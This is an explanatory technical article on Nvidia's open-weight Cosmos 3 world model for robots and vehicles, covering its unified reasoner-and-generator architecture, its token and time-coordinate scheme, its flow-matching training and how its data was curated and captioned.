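# Nvidia's Cosmos 3: a world model for synthetic data and physical reasoning

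## What Cosmos 3 is and the problem it addresses

Cosmos 3 is a family of artificial intelligence models that the American chip maker Nvidia released in 2026 for robots, self-driving vehicles and camera systems. Nvidia calls these machines physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the real world. A Cosmos 3 model can answer questions about a filmed scene, generate video with sound, and predict or choose the movements of a robot or a vehicle. The models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the trained networks, run them and train them further. One of their main purposes is to make synthetic data, which is training data that comes from a simulator or a generative model rather than from recordings of the world.

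### The shortage of training data

Language models learn from text that people had already written for other reasons, but robots have no comparable supply of training data. To pick up a cup, a robot has to learn which movements bring its hand to the cup, and an ordinary video of someone picking up a cup doesn't record those movements in a form a machine can execute. Nvidia's *How Cosmos 3 Helps Physical AI Think Before It Acts*, a blog post from the June 2026 launch, lists what such a record contains: joint angles, gripper positions and the points along a trajectory. People usually collect this data by steering a real robot through the task repeatedly while a computer stores the camera images and motor commands together. Each hour of data takes at least an hour of work, on a robot that someone has to buy, set up and repair.

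Rare situations make the shortage worse. Nvidia's examples are a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars, a forklift whose path a factory's safety system has to predict, and a warehouse robot that faces an arrangement of objects new to it. A fleet of test cars can drive for a long time before it records such a pedestrian, and then it records the event only once, at one speed and in one light. Developers could stage such events, but collisions damage equipment and can injure people. According to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026), Nvidia wants the model to generate robot collisions and unusual road events for this reason.

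Recording is only part of the difficulty, because robots also learn by trial and error. This trains the robot's policy, the model that chooses its actions from what it sees and what it is told to do. Most attempts early in training fail, and on a real machine each failure takes time and may break something. *Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's technical report on the models, says that training in the real world is "slow, expensive, and could be dangerous", and calls for simulated worlds in which machines can practise instead. Nvidia has an interest in making the shortage look severe, because it sells the chips and software on which developers would run those worlds. But some data is clearly impractical to collect in the real world, such as video of a thousand staged car crashes.

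### Two existing remedies

The older remedy is the physics simulator. Engineers build a scene from 3D objects and give each one a shape, a mass and a surface friction. The program then calculates, in very small time steps, how forces and contacts move everything. Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, works this way. Because the program stores the exact position of every object, it can output each pixel's distance from the camera, or each object's outline, without anyone labeling them by hand. Simulation also scales well. Docca (2026), in *Practice Makes Precise* on Nvidia's blog, describes researchers training thousands of simulated robots in parallel and notes that simulators have long been used to teach robots to walk and roll.

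Simulators also have drawbacks. Someone has to build the scene, and the simulator reproduces only the physics that someone has programmed. Soft and flexible objects are harder to simulate than rigid boxes. As recently as November 2026, Docca presented it as news that Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot-training framework, could model cables and cloth through closer integration with a physics engine called Newton, and gave the example of a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip. The engine may also need tuning for a particular job. In a March press release, Nvidia (2026) said that a company called Lightwheel was helping to develop and calibrate Newton so that Samsung's assembly robots could learn to handle cables. A policy can come to depend on errors in the simulated physics and then fail on the real robot. Unrealistic images can also cause problems, because a policy trained only on clean computer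 graphics may cope badly with the glare, dirt and clutter in images from a real camera.

The newer solution is a learned video model, a neural network trained on a large amount of recorded video that can generate new video. It can start from a sentence or a photograph, so nobody has to build a scene. Cloth, smoke and wet asphalt look right without anyone having programmed them, because the network learned their appearance from footage.

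Such a model does not calculate forces. It contains no table of masses or law of contact, only regularities learned from its training videos. A generated cup usually falls when a hand lets go of it because cups in videos do, but nothing in the program guarantees it. Errors grow as the video gets longer. When a model generates a long scene piece by piece, each new piece starts from the model's earlier output, so a finger slightly out of place in one frame becomes part of the starting point for the next. *Cosmos 3 splits physics simulation from rendering*, a personal blog post by O'Shei (2026), describes how these small errors compound until an intended grip degrades into visual noise. O'Shei considers it far more reliable to let a physics engine work out the geometry first and to generate the camera images afterwards. The post gives no measurements to support this comparison, but compounding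 error is a real weakness of any model that builds on its own predictions.

An ordinary video generator also produces pictures without the matching motor commands, so a robot learning from its videos has no record of how to move. Cosmos 3 is a learned model and has the same weakness in physics, but Nvidia designed it to handle actions as well as pictures, and developers can couple it to a simulator that supplies the geometry.

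### The concepts behind the model

A world model predicts how a scene will change, often in response to actions. Given a picture of a table and the command "move the arm ten centimetres to the left", it should predict what the table will look like afterwards. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the term into machine learning in 1990, and in 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a video game inside a simulation that its own world model generated. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a world model. Cosmos 3 produces its predictions as video, as does Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model on which the robotaxi company Waymo based a driving simulator in February 2026.

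Cosmos 3 is built from transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of units called tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or a fragment of one. In Cosmos 3, it can also be a patch of video, a slice of sound or a single action, such as one small movement of a robot's wrist. The network passes the sequence through many layers, and in each layer an operation called attention gives each token a weighted mix of information from other tokens, so the word "cup" in an instruction can influence how the network processes the image patch that shows the cup.

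A vision-language model, now usually a transformer, takes in text together with images or video and writes text in reply, one token at a time. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the sequence, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

A diffusion model generates data by removing noise. During training, software adds random noise to real images or videos, and the network learns to estimate how to remove it. To generate a new image or video, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, gradually turning the noise into a picture or clip. All parts of the picture or clip form together, whereas a language model generates one word at a time.

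Cosmos 3 writes text token by token and produces images, video, sound and actions by removing noise. The network has a separate part for each method, a reasoner for text and a generator for everything else.

### From three kinds of model to one

Before Cosmos 3, Nvidia offered these functions in separate lines of Cosmos models. An Nvidia information page updated in August lists three main lines (Nvidia, 2026).

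| Earlier line | Input | Output | Counterpart in Cosmos 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Predict | Text, an image or a video | Video of what could happen next | Generator |
| Cosmos Transfer | Text and a control video, such as a depth map or an edge map | Realistic video that follows the control video | Generator, except in the smallest model as of August 2026 |
| Cosmos Reason | Text with images or video | Text: an answer about the scene, with steps of reasoning | Reasoner |

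Transfer most directly combined the two remedies for the data shortage. A developer could run a scene in a simulator, export each pixel's distance from the camera, and have Transfer generate a video with the same layout and motion but the look of a real recording. A developer might use Reason, which did not generate video, to describe a traffic scene or plan a robot's next steps.

Nvidia had begun to merge its models before 2026. The research page *World Simulation With Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* presents Predict 2.5, a 2025 update, as a combination of three earlier models, one that started from text, one from an image and one from a video. The combined model could generate up to 30 seconds of video and show a scene from several cameras. But prediction, transfer and reasoning remained in separate models, so a developer who wanted all three had to pass results between them. Nvidia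 also released them at different times, offering Predict and Transfer for open download in a 2025 press release while Reason was still in early access.

Nvidia's researchers criticize this division in *Cosmos 3* using the example of a home robot that has to clear the table after dinner. With separate models, the robot needs a vision-language model to find the dishes and write a plan, and another model to turn the plan into arm movements. It also needs a forward dynamics model, which predicts future video from the present scene and a given series of actions, to check whether a movement would, for instance, knock over a glass. Each model has to separately locate the glass and learn how glasses behave.

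The researchers call this division wasteful and argue that it limits what each model can learn. A model has to anticipate what will happen in a scene to interpret it well, and it needs a compact representation of the current scene to generate a plausible future. If both tasks require the same knowledge, a single network trained on both should learn more from its data. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the table-clearing example only illustrates it. Testing it requires comparing models trained on both tasks with models trained on each task separately.

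Cosmos 3 does the work of all three earlier lines. It also adds sound and treats actions as a type of data, just as it does images and text. Depending on which tokens a developer supplies and which the model generates, the same network can describe a video, continue it, predict the result of a robot's movement or propose the movement itself.

The merger is more complete in the design than in the released models, which share one architecture but each have their own weights. Alongside its general models, Nvidia released versions with additional training for making images from text, animating a still image and controlling a particular type of robot arm. The table-clearing robot would probably also need its own version, trained further on its own arms, cameras and kitchen. *Cosmos 3* describes such specialisation as one of three uses for the model. The second is producing synthetic data, which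 the researchers expect to matter most in the near term. The third, which they consider a long-term use, is generating whole environments in which robots can train.

In its press release for the launch, Nvidia (2026) said Cosmos 3 cuts the time needed to train and evaluate physical AI "from months to days", but cited no experiment for the figure.

### Release timeline

Nvidia first announced Cosmos 3 on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference, in San Jose. In one press release that day, Nvidia called it the first model to unify the generation of synthetic worlds, reasoning about images and the simulation of actions. In another, Nvidia (2026) wrote that the model was "expected to come soon". The public could not yet download any part of it. The releases also name robotics companies, such as Skild AI and FieldAI, that were already using "Cosmos" to generate data. Since Cosmos 3 was not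 yet out, they were presumably using earlier Cosmos models.

The weights followed on 1 June, when Nvidia launched the model in Taipei. Developers could download two sizes, Nano and the larger Super, along with training code, synthetic datasets and a benchmark for judging generated video. The August information page dates the release to 31 May, possibly because it was still 31 May in California when the launch took place in Taiwan. On its technical blog, Nvidia offered the reasoner as a packaged service for immediate use, but the equivalent package for the generator was still to come. In August Nvidia still hosted versions of the older Transfer and Reason lines for developers to try, though it steered new projects to Cosmos 3.

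Edge, the smallest size, was still "coming soon" in June. Nvidia (2026) announced it in Tokyo on 15 July as a model that runs on Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other devices, so a machine can interpret its surroundings and predict its actions without connecting to a data centre.

On 5 November, Joshi (2026) announced the latest additions in *New NVIDIA Cosmos 3 Open Models for Interactive World Simulation*. According to O'Shei, there are four new models, each the size of Nano, including one that takes its geometry from a conventional physics simulator and one that predicts video directly from a two-armed robot's control signals.

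## How one network handles text, video, sound and actions

Suppose a developer gives Cosmos 3 a photograph of a cup at the edge of a table, writes "the cup falls and breaks on the floor", and asks for about eight seconds of video with sound. A transformer works only on tokens, and each token is a list of numbers of a fixed length. That length is 4,096 in Nano, the 16-billion-parameter model, and 5,120 in Super, the 64-billion-parameter model. An encoder is a program that converts one type of data into these lists. Cosmos 3 has several encoders because words, pictures and sound waves have little in common as raw data.

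### Encoders

Text needs the least preparation. Software splits it into tokens and looks up the list of numbers the model has learned for each one.

Pictures can enter the network by two routes. To interpret a picture, the model uses a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and computes a description of each square in the context of the others. A small additional network merges each block of two by two squares into one token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. These tokens mostly encode meaning, for example that the area contains the handle of a cup. According to *Cosmos 3*, Nvidia started with a vision transformer that had already learned to relate pictures to text, and trained it further together with the reasoner. For a video, the software also inserts timestamps between the frames as ordinary text, which helps the reasoner answer questions about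 when something happened.

The generator needs tokens that keep enough visual detail for software to turn them back into pixels. Nvidia took the video compressor from Wan2.2, an open video model from Alibaba. The compressor is a variational autoencoder, in which one network shrinks a video into a compressed form called a latent and another reconstructs the video from it. The first network shrinks the video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in both height and width. Merging each two-by-two block of neighbouring values then raises the factor for height and width to 32.

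Nvidia kept this compressor's weights fixed while training Cosmos 3, so the generator could learn from latents whose meaning did not change. But Cosmos 3 also inherits the compressor's limits. If the compressor blurs a thin cable or the point where a fingertip touches an object, further training of the generator cannot make the reconstruction sharper.

A separate frozen compressor converts stereo sound, sampled 48,000 times a second, into 25 tokens a second, each covering 1,920 samples. Actions pass through a simple linear projection specific to each embodiment, meaning the particular robot, vehicle or pair of hands that moves. A similar linear layer converts each video or sound latent to the length the transformer requires. The model then adds a learned list of numbers that marks each token as vision, sound or action, because the same weights process all three.

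The size of the cup video follows from these factors. The default clip in Nvidia's *Cosmos*, the company's code repository for the models, has 189 frames of 832 by 480 pixels and runs at 24 frames a second, or just under eight seconds. The compressor encodes the opening frame alone and then takes the remaining 188 frames in groups of four:

- Time: 1 + 188 / 4 = 48 latent frames
- Width: 832 / 32 = 26 tokens
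- Height: 480 / 32 = 15 tokens
- Total: 48 × 26 × 15 = 18,720 tokens

The uncompressed clip has about 75 million pixels, and a typical token represents 4,096 of them. This compression makes the computation feasible, because attention compares every video token with every other. The clip's 18,720 video tokens form about 350 million pairs, and the network repeats the comparison many times in each layer. Halving the compression in both height and width would produce four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs. The sound lasts 7.9 seconds and, at 25 tokens a second, adds only 197 tokens, about one per cent of the video total.

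### Two sets of weights in every layer

The software arranges all these tokens in one sequence with a fixed order. The reasoner's tokens come first, representing the text and any images or videos that went through the vision transformer. Two special tokens mark the end of the text and the start of generation. The generator's tokens follow in the order of vision, sound and actions.

The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, 36 in Nano and 64 in Super. A standard transformer layer applies attention, then a feed-forward network that processes each token separately, with normalisation steps to keep the numbers in a workable range. It uses the same weights for every token. Cosmos 3 instead uses a mixture-of-transformers design, in which each layer has two complete sets of weights, one for the reasoner's tokens and one for the generator's. A token's place in the sequence determines which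 set processes it.

Nano has 16 billion parameters because Nvidia built it from an 8-billion-parameter transformer and duplicated the weights. The extra weights take up memory but add little computation per token, because each token passes through only one set. The generator's weights began as a copy of the reasoner's trained weights, so the generator started with what the reasoner had learned about objects such as cups and tables. Its weights then changed as it learned to produce images and video.

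The design comes from *Mixture-of-Transformers* (2024), which introduced it to reduce the compute needed to train a model on several types of data. That paper gave each modality its own weights, so text tokens used one set and image tokens another, but applied attention across all tokens. Nvidia divided the weights by task instead. The model processes the photograph of the cup with the reasoner's weights if the developer asks a question about it, and with the generator's weights if it is the opening frame of a new video. Nvidia also restricted which tokens can influence which.

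The two modes share the attention operation, but each has its own weights for preparing tokens for it, although Nvidia's repository describes them as sharing "multimodal attention layers". The Cosmos 3 code in vLLM, an open-source program for running AI models, has separate attention modules for understanding and generation.

### Joint attention

To carry out attention, a layer computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information the token needs, the key represents what information it can offer, and the value is the information itself. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of the other tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to average the values. With all the queries stacked in a table *Q*, the keys in *K* and the values in *V*, the calculation is

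$$\mathrm{Attn}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where *d* is the length of one query, 128 in all three sizes of Cosmos 3, and softmax is the function that turns the comparison results into weights.

Cosmos 3 applies this operation twice in each layer. With *R* for the reasoner's tokens and *G* for the generator's, the two equations in *Cosmos 3* are

$$O_R = \mathrm{Attn}_{\mathrm{causal}}(Q_R,\; K_R,\; V_R)$$

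$$O_G = \mathrm{Attn}_{\mathrm{full}}(Q_G,\; [K_R; K_G],\; [V_R; V_G])$$

The semicolon means the software places one table after the other. "Causal" means a token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it. "Full" means a token receives information from every token in the tables, including later ones.

For example, in a short sequence of three text tokens, "cup", "falls" and "down", followed by two video tokens, "falls" can receive information from "cup" and itself, but not from "down" or the video. Each video token can receive information from all three words and both video tokens. Every part of the video can therefore depend on the whole prompt and on earlier and later parts of the clip, which helps keep the cup's shape and colour consistent.

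Information flows only from the reasoner to the generator, mainly to protect the reasoner's ability to write. Nvidia built the reasoner from a vision-language model that learned to predict each word from the words before it, and its weights are suited to that task. The reasoner wasn't trained on the generator's video tokens, which contain only random noise at the start of generation, so they would interfere with its interpretation of the prompt without adding any information.

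The restriction also saves computation. The generator removes noise in many small steps (35 in the repository's sample request), and its tokens change at every step. The reasoner's tokens do not depend on the generator's, so they stay the same. The software can therefore compute the reasoner's keys and values once and reuse them at each step without affecting the quality of the video.

The drawback is that the reasoner cannot check a video while the generator is making it. If the cup begins to sink through the table top, nothing in the reasoner's half of the network changes. A developer who wants the reasoner to evaluate the video has to wait until it is finished and then submit it as a new input through the vision transformer.

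Within a single run, the design lets understanding help generation but not the reverse. This qualifies Nvidia's argument that the two should share one network because each helps the other. Nvidia also froze the reasoner's weights while pre-training the generator on images, video and sound, so the reasoner could not learn from that stage how objects move. Nvidia ran experiments to test whether the reasoner improves the generated video.

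The one-way design also lets a developer run the reasoner alone, but generation always uses both halves, according to Nvidia's technical blog. A warehouse camera system that only answers questions can therefore leave the generator's weights out of memory, while a robot that generates actions needs both sets of weights.

General-purpose attention software could handle the two attention patterns together, but it wasted part of the chip's capacity on blocked pairs of tokens. Nvidia's engineers split the work into two calls per layer, one for each equation, which made Nano's training 22 per cent faster. Their software also keeps clips separate when it processes several at once, so another clip's prompt cannot affect the clip of the falling cup.

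### Clean and noisy tokens

The generator's part of the sequence can contain both clean and noisy tokens. Clean tokens encode material the developer supplies, such as a photograph. Noisy tokens start as random numbers, and the generator gradually turns them into the output. Clean tokens come before noisy ones of the same type. Which tokens are clean determines the task, while the weights and attention equations stay the same.

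| Task | Reasoner's tokens | Clean generator tokens | Noisy generator tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question | Text, with any images or video | None | None |
| Text to image | Text | None | One latent frame |
| Text to video | Text | None | All latent frames |
| Image to video | Text | First latent frame | All later latent frames |
| Video continuation | Text | First two latent frames | All later latent frames |
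| Video transfer | Text | All latent frames of the control video | All latent frames of the new video |

The cup request is an image-to-video task. The photograph becomes the first latent frame, with 390 clean tokens, and the other 47 latent frames start as 18,330 noisy tokens. The 197 sound tokens that follow also start noisy. Because attention connects all these tokens, the generator can produce the sound of the crash and the picture of the breaking cup together. If the developer removes the photograph and makes the first latent frame noisy too, the same network must generate the cup and the table from the text.

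To continue a video, the developer supplies five frames, which the compressor turns into two latent frames, one for the first frame and one for the next four. At 24 frames a second, five frames cover about a fifth of a second, but they can show which way the cup is moving and how fast. A single photograph doesn't show either, so the network has to fill them in.

In video transfer, the model receives the control video as a complete second video. If a simulator has calculated the fall of the cup, the depth map from that simulation becomes 48 clean latent frames, followed by 48 noisy ones. The generator then produces colours, textures and lighting, while the clean frames supply the shape of the scene at each moment. The generator learns to follow the depth map from training examples, but the equations don't force an exact match, so a developer still has to check the result.

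Actions fit the same scheme. The network models forward dynamics when the actions are clean and the video is noisy, models inverse dynamics when the video is clean and the actions are noisy, and acts as a policy when both the actions and the future video are noisy.

The scheme allows more combinations than the released models support. For instance, the network could in principle generate sound alone from a sequence with text and noisy sound tokens but no video, but according to Nvidia's repository, the models produce sound only along with video. Edge, which also lacks video transfer, does not produce sound at all. An arrangement of tokens is useful only if Nvidia has trained the network on examples of it.

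### How many clips fit in the token window

Nvidia trained the generator on sequences of up to 74,000 tokens. A short clip would leave most of a sequence empty, so the training software packs several clips into one sequence. Three clips like the cup video take 3 × 18,720 = 56,160 tokens, which leaves 17,840 for prompts, sound and shorter items. A fourth would bring the total to 74,880, which is over the limit before counting any text.

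This agrees with Nvidia's own tests of running several requests together, which allowed at most three 189-frame clips at 832 by 480 pixels and one at 1280 by 720. The larger picture has 40 columns and 22 or 23 rows of tokens, depending on rounding, so one clip takes at least 42,000 tokens and two do not fit. At the lowest resolution, 320 by 192, a clip takes 2,880 tokens, so 25 should fit. Nvidia lists a maximum of six at that resolution, so the token limit cannot be the only constraint.

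The window also limits clip length. At 1280 by 720, a 400-frame video would need at least 88,000 tokens, while a 300-frame video needs at most 69,000. Nvidia so trained on clips of up to 400 frames at the lower resolutions but no more than 300 at the highest.

Video transfer uses many tokens because the control video takes as many as the new one. A 189-frame transfer at 832 by 480 needs 37,440 tokens, so the training window holds one such example instead of three. At 1280 by 720, the same transfer would need more than 84,000 tokens and would not fit. The sample depth-transfer request in Nvidia's repository uses 121 frames at that resolution, about four seconds at 30 frames a second, and needs at most 57,040 tokens. The request also has a setting for the number of frames per chunk. A developer who wants a longer transfer at this resolution may have to generate it in pieces, and errors can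 carry over from one piece to the next.

### A shared time axis

Attention by itself does not depend on the order of the tokens. Shuffling the video tokens would not change the result of comparing any query with any key. Cosmos 3 therefore encodes each token's position with rotary position embedding, which rotates the numbers in each query and key by angles that depend on that position. When the layer compares a query with a key, the effect of the rotation depends only on the distance between their positions.

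Cosmos 3 gives each token three position coordinates: time, height and width. A video token's time coordinate gives its latent frame, and its height and width give its place in the 15 by 26 grid. Sound and action tokens have no place in the picture, so their height and width are always zero. For text, all three coordinates are the same number, which goes up by one with each token, as in an ordinary language model.

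In video transfer, the software restarts the coordinate count for each video, so the control video and the new video have identical coordinates. The token for the cup's depth two seconds into the clip therefore has the same coordinates as the token for the cup's appearance at that moment. The generator can use this to match them directly, although they are thousands of tokens apart in the sequence.

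Plain counts would not work as time coordinates, however, because different types of data have different numbers of tokens per second. Suppose the cup hits the floor after three seconds. In a video at 24 frames a second, that moment falls in latent frame 18, counting from zero, and the matching sound is in token 75. If both coordinates were plain counts, the sound would have the same time coordinate as latent frame 75, which comes 12.5 seconds into a video, after this one has ended.

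Nvidia solves this by changing the size of the step. Each new token in a stream moves the time coordinate forward by

$$\text{time step} = \frac{6}{\text{tokens per second}}$$

A whole latent frame of video counts as one token here because all its tokens share the same time. The number 6 is 24 frames a second, the most common frame rate in Nvidia's training data, divided by the compressor's factor of 4.

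| Data | Tokens per second | Time step |
|---|---|---|
| Video at 10 frames a second | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Video at 24 frames a second | 6 | 1 |
| Video at 30 frames a second | 7.5 | 0.8 |
| Sound | 25 | 0.24 |
| Robot actions at 15 a second | 15 | 0.4 |

The time coordinate always advances by 6 per second. The crash of the cup, in sound token 75, has the coordinate 75 × 0.24 = 18, the same as latent frame 18 of the video at 24 frames a second. In a video at 30 frames a second, the impact comes between latent frames 22 and 23, whose coordinates are 17.6 and 18.4. The same fall therefore covers the same range of coordinates whatever the camera's frame rate.

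The first generation of Cosmos models, described in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), already adjusted the time coordinate to the video's frame rate. Cosmos 3 extends this adjustment to sound and actions, which the network may have to generate at the same time as the video. It also gives the generator the frame rate and duration in the text prompt.

Nvidia tested both methods by training four versions of Nano: one with neither, one with only the text, one with only the adjusted time steps, and one with both. Each version generated three five-second clips for each of about 400 prompts, with roughly 100 prompts at each of four frame rates between 10 and 30 frames a second. Nvidia scored the clips automatically for motion fidelity, which compares the amount of movement with that in real videos and penalises large differences between clips from the same prompt.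 It then multiplied this score by one for visual quality.

| Version | Visual quality | Motion fidelity | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 12.89 | 0.66 | 8.51 |
| Frame rate and duration in the text | 12.99 | 0.72 | 9.28 |
| Adjusted time steps | 13.03 | 0.74 | 9.63 |
| Both | 12.84 | 0.76 | 9.81 |

Adjusting the time steps helped more than the text did, and almost all of the gain came from motion. Using both was only slightly better than adjusting the steps alone, and with one training run per version, that difference could be partly chance. The test shows that the amount of movement better suits the frame rate, but this is only half of the reason for a shared axis. It did not measure whether a sound coincides with the event that causes it or whether an action lines up with the right frame.

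### The gap between text and video

Nvidia's researchers tried starting the video's time coordinates where the text's ended. For a prompt with 300 tokens, numbered 0 to 299, the first latent frame would have the time coordinate 300. With this numbering, the opening frames came out with excessively strong colours and a checkerboard pattern. The problem was worse in the larger models, especially Super.

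They suspect the damage occurred because the last word and the first frame were so close in position. Neighbouring positions produce nearly identical rotations, so the network may have had trouble telling where the text ended and the picture began. The damage appeared in the frames nearest the text, which fits this explanation.

Nvidia's remedy, based on a similar one in Tencent's image model HunyuanImage 3.0, was to add 15,000 to the time coordinate of every vision, sound and action token. In the example, the video now starts at about 15,300. At the video's scale of 6 units per second, this offset equals almost 42 minutes, far longer than any clip the model makes. It changes only the numbering, so it takes up no space in the 74,000-token window. The sound of the cup crashing stays aligned with the picture because both move by the same amount.

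Nvidia uses the same gap in all its Cosmos 3 models. The researchers report that it addressed the artefacts, but they don't include it in their published ablation studies, which test design choices one at a time. So it is unclear how much smaller the gap could be, or whether the closeness of the positions caused the artefacts.

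## How the generator is trained and how it produces a video

To make the cup video, the generator turns random numbers into images of a falling cup and the sound of a crash. Nvidia trained it to do this on hundreds of millions of real clips with random noise added.

### Flow matching

Nvidia trains the generator by flow matching, a variety of diffusion training that places the clean data and the noise at opposite ends of a straight line. For each training example, the software takes the clean latent $x_0$ from the compressor, draws random numbers $\epsilon$ of the same shape, picks a noise level $\sigma$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

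$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

At a noise level of 0 the mixture is the clean video, and at 1 it is pure noise. As the noise level rises, the mixture moves along the line at a constant velocity:

$$v^{*} = \frac{dx_\sigma}{d\sigma} = \epsilon - x_0$$

The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the conditions *c*, such as the prompt and any clean frames, and it outputs an estimate of this velocity. Training reduces the squared error of the estimate,

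$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| m \odot \big(v_\theta(x_\sigma, \sigma, c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big) \big\|^2$$

where *m* is 1 for noisy tokens and 0 for clean ones. The mask means that the network earns nothing by copying the photograph it already has.

Suppose one number in the clean latent is 0.8 and the noise drawn for it is −0.4. At a noise level of 0.5, the mixture is 0.2 and the velocity is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. With the exact velocity, a single step of 0.5 back along the line would recover the clean value, since 0.2 − 0.5 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

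Many different videos could have produced the same mixture, so the network cannot determine the exact velocity. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the average of the velocities for all those videos. At the start of generation, this average covers every video that fits the prompt and the photograph, with the cup falling left or right and breaking in many ways, so one big step would produce a blur. The software instead takes a small step and runs the network again on the slightly cleaner mixture. Fewer videos fit this mixture, so the new estimate is more specific.

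During training, the software draws separate noise levels for video, sound and actions. For images, sound and actions, it takes a number from a bell curve and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, which favours medium noise. For video, it uses mode sampling, a method from the video model Waver that picks very low and very high noise more often. *Cosmos 3* reports that mode sampling gave better quality but gives no figures. *CausalWAM* (2026), a robot-control paper by outside developers who trained Nano further, lists the same split between video and everything else.

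### Why larger pictures get more noise

After drawing a noise level *u*, the software shifts it upwards:

$$\sigma = \frac{s\,u}{1 + (s-1)\,u}$$

A shift *s* of 1 leaves the noise level unchanged. A shift of 5 raises a noise level of 0.5 to 2.5 / 3 = 0.83, so if half the draws were above 0.5, half of all training examples now have a noise level above 0.83. Nvidia uses larger shifts for larger pictures and raised all the shifts for mid-training.

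| Resolution tier | Typical frame | Pre-training shift | 0.5 becomes | Mid-training shift | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256p | 320 × 192 | 1 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 480p | 832 × 480 | 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 720p | 1280 × 720 | 5 | 0.83 | 10 | 0.91 |

The researchers give only a practical reason for the increase in mid-training, which is that it helped with motion and reduced artefacts over time and at high resolution. But the link with picture size follows from how noise averages out. A pale table top in a 1280 by 720 frame covers 15 times as many pixels as in a 320 by 192 frame, and about 15 times as many latent values. Random noise partly cancels when a network averages over many values, and having 15 times as many shrinks it by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. At the same noise level, the table is therefore much easier to make out in the larger frame. The network would get little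 practice at working out where a table should go, because one would nearly always still be visible.

The shift formula corrects for exactly this. It can also be written as

$$\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma} = s\,\frac{u}{1-u}$$

so it multiplies the ratio of noise to signal by *s*. Hiding the table equally well at 1280 by 720 would take a shift of 3.9, and at 832 by 480 a shift of about 2.5. Nvidia's pre-training values of 5 and 3 are somewhat higher. Video gives a reason to go higher still, since neighbouring frames repeat most of each other's content and offer the network yet more values to average.

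### From raw video to training clips

Nvidia started with 3 billion raw videos and 7.8 billion raw images, whose origin it describes only as "diverse data sources". After filtering, 347.7 million video clips and 767 million images remained for pre-training. Filtering kept about one in ten images, but the share of video kept can't be calculated from these figures because one video can yield many clips.

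First, a program called TransNetV2 detected scene changes so that the videos could be cut into clips that each show one continuous shot. Without this step, the generator would learn that one place can turn into another between two frames. Other software trimmed black borders and converted everything to one file format.

Nvidia then removed duplicates. A neural network converted each image or clip into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a clustering program sorted these lists into 20,000 groups for images and 20,000 for videos. Comparing every clip with every other would have taken far too long, so the software compared items only within their own group and dropped near-duplicates.

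Nvidia's vision-language models sorted what was left into 47 categories and tagged its faults. Images had to reach a minimum score for visual appeal, and Nvidia removed collages, watermarked pictures, pornographic or otherwise unsafe content, and pictures of objects on plain white backgrounds. Videos received three quality scores and about 100 yes-or-no tags. Nvidia rejected videos that had a split screen, a rotated picture or no movement. It did not reject videos for text overlays, motion blur or compression noise, so the generator also learned to produce these faults, and developers have to steer it away from them later.

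Of the surviving videos, 97.3 per cent are in the widescreen 16:9 format, compared with 52 per cent of the images. The generator accepts five picture formats, but it was trained on very little upright or square video.

### Captions in JSON

Every training clip and image needs a caption so that the generator can learn to connect words with what they describe. Nvidia's researchers first tried captions in ordinary prose and found that they were usually accurate but left things out, especially in crowded scenes. A caption might mention a cup and a table but omit the chair behind them, the direction of the light or the camera's movement. The generator cannot learn to follow instructions about camera movement if the captions rarely mention it.

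They therefore switched to JSON, a text format made of named fields, and used it for all images and videos in every stage. The fields cover each subject's appearance, position and pose, the background, the lighting, the camera and any visible text. Videos add a timeline of actions, changes in each subject, camera movement and sound. A much shortened caption for the cup video could look like this:

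```json
{
  "subjects": [{
    "description": "white ceramic cup",
    "location": "right edge of the table",
    "action": "tips over and falls",
    "state_changes": "whole at first, in pieces after the impact"
  }],
  "cinematography": {"camera_motion": "static"},
  "actions": [{"time": "0:03", "description": "the cup hits the floor"}],
  "audio_description": "a sharp crack, then fragments scattering on tile",
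  "duration": "0:07",
  "fps": 24,
  "resolution": {"W": 832, "H": 480}
}
```

Nvidia fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, to write captions, one for images and one for videos. The image captioner describes each quarter of a picture and its centre separately, which makes it less likely to miss a small object in a corner. For videos, Nvidia added a second annotation pass that covers only what changes over time.

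The researchers tested the captions on difficult scenes in two ways. To find invented details, a vision-language model split each caption into single claims and checked each one against the picture. To find omissions, a language model checked the caption against a list of facts that people had compiled. *Cosmos 3* reports that the structured format left out much less while remaining accurate, but it gives no figures. A generator trained only on long JSON captions is poorly prepared for a one-line request, so the user's request must first be converted into that format.

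### Pre-training

In pre-training, the generator learns to make images, video and sound in general. The reasoner and both compressors stay frozen, so only the generator's weights change.

| | Nano | Super |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training tokens | 31.05 trillion | 17.86 trillion |
| Mid-training tokens | 2.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion |
| Nvidia GB200 GPUs | 1,024 | 2,048 |

Super trained on just over half as many tokens as Nano, but each token passes through about four times as many weights, so Super's pre-training took more than twice as much computation. At the speeds Nvidia measured, pre-training would have taken about 1.5 million GPU-hours for Nano and 2.4 million for Super. The number of weeks is less clear, because a table caption in the same report gives twice as many GPUs for the speed measurements.

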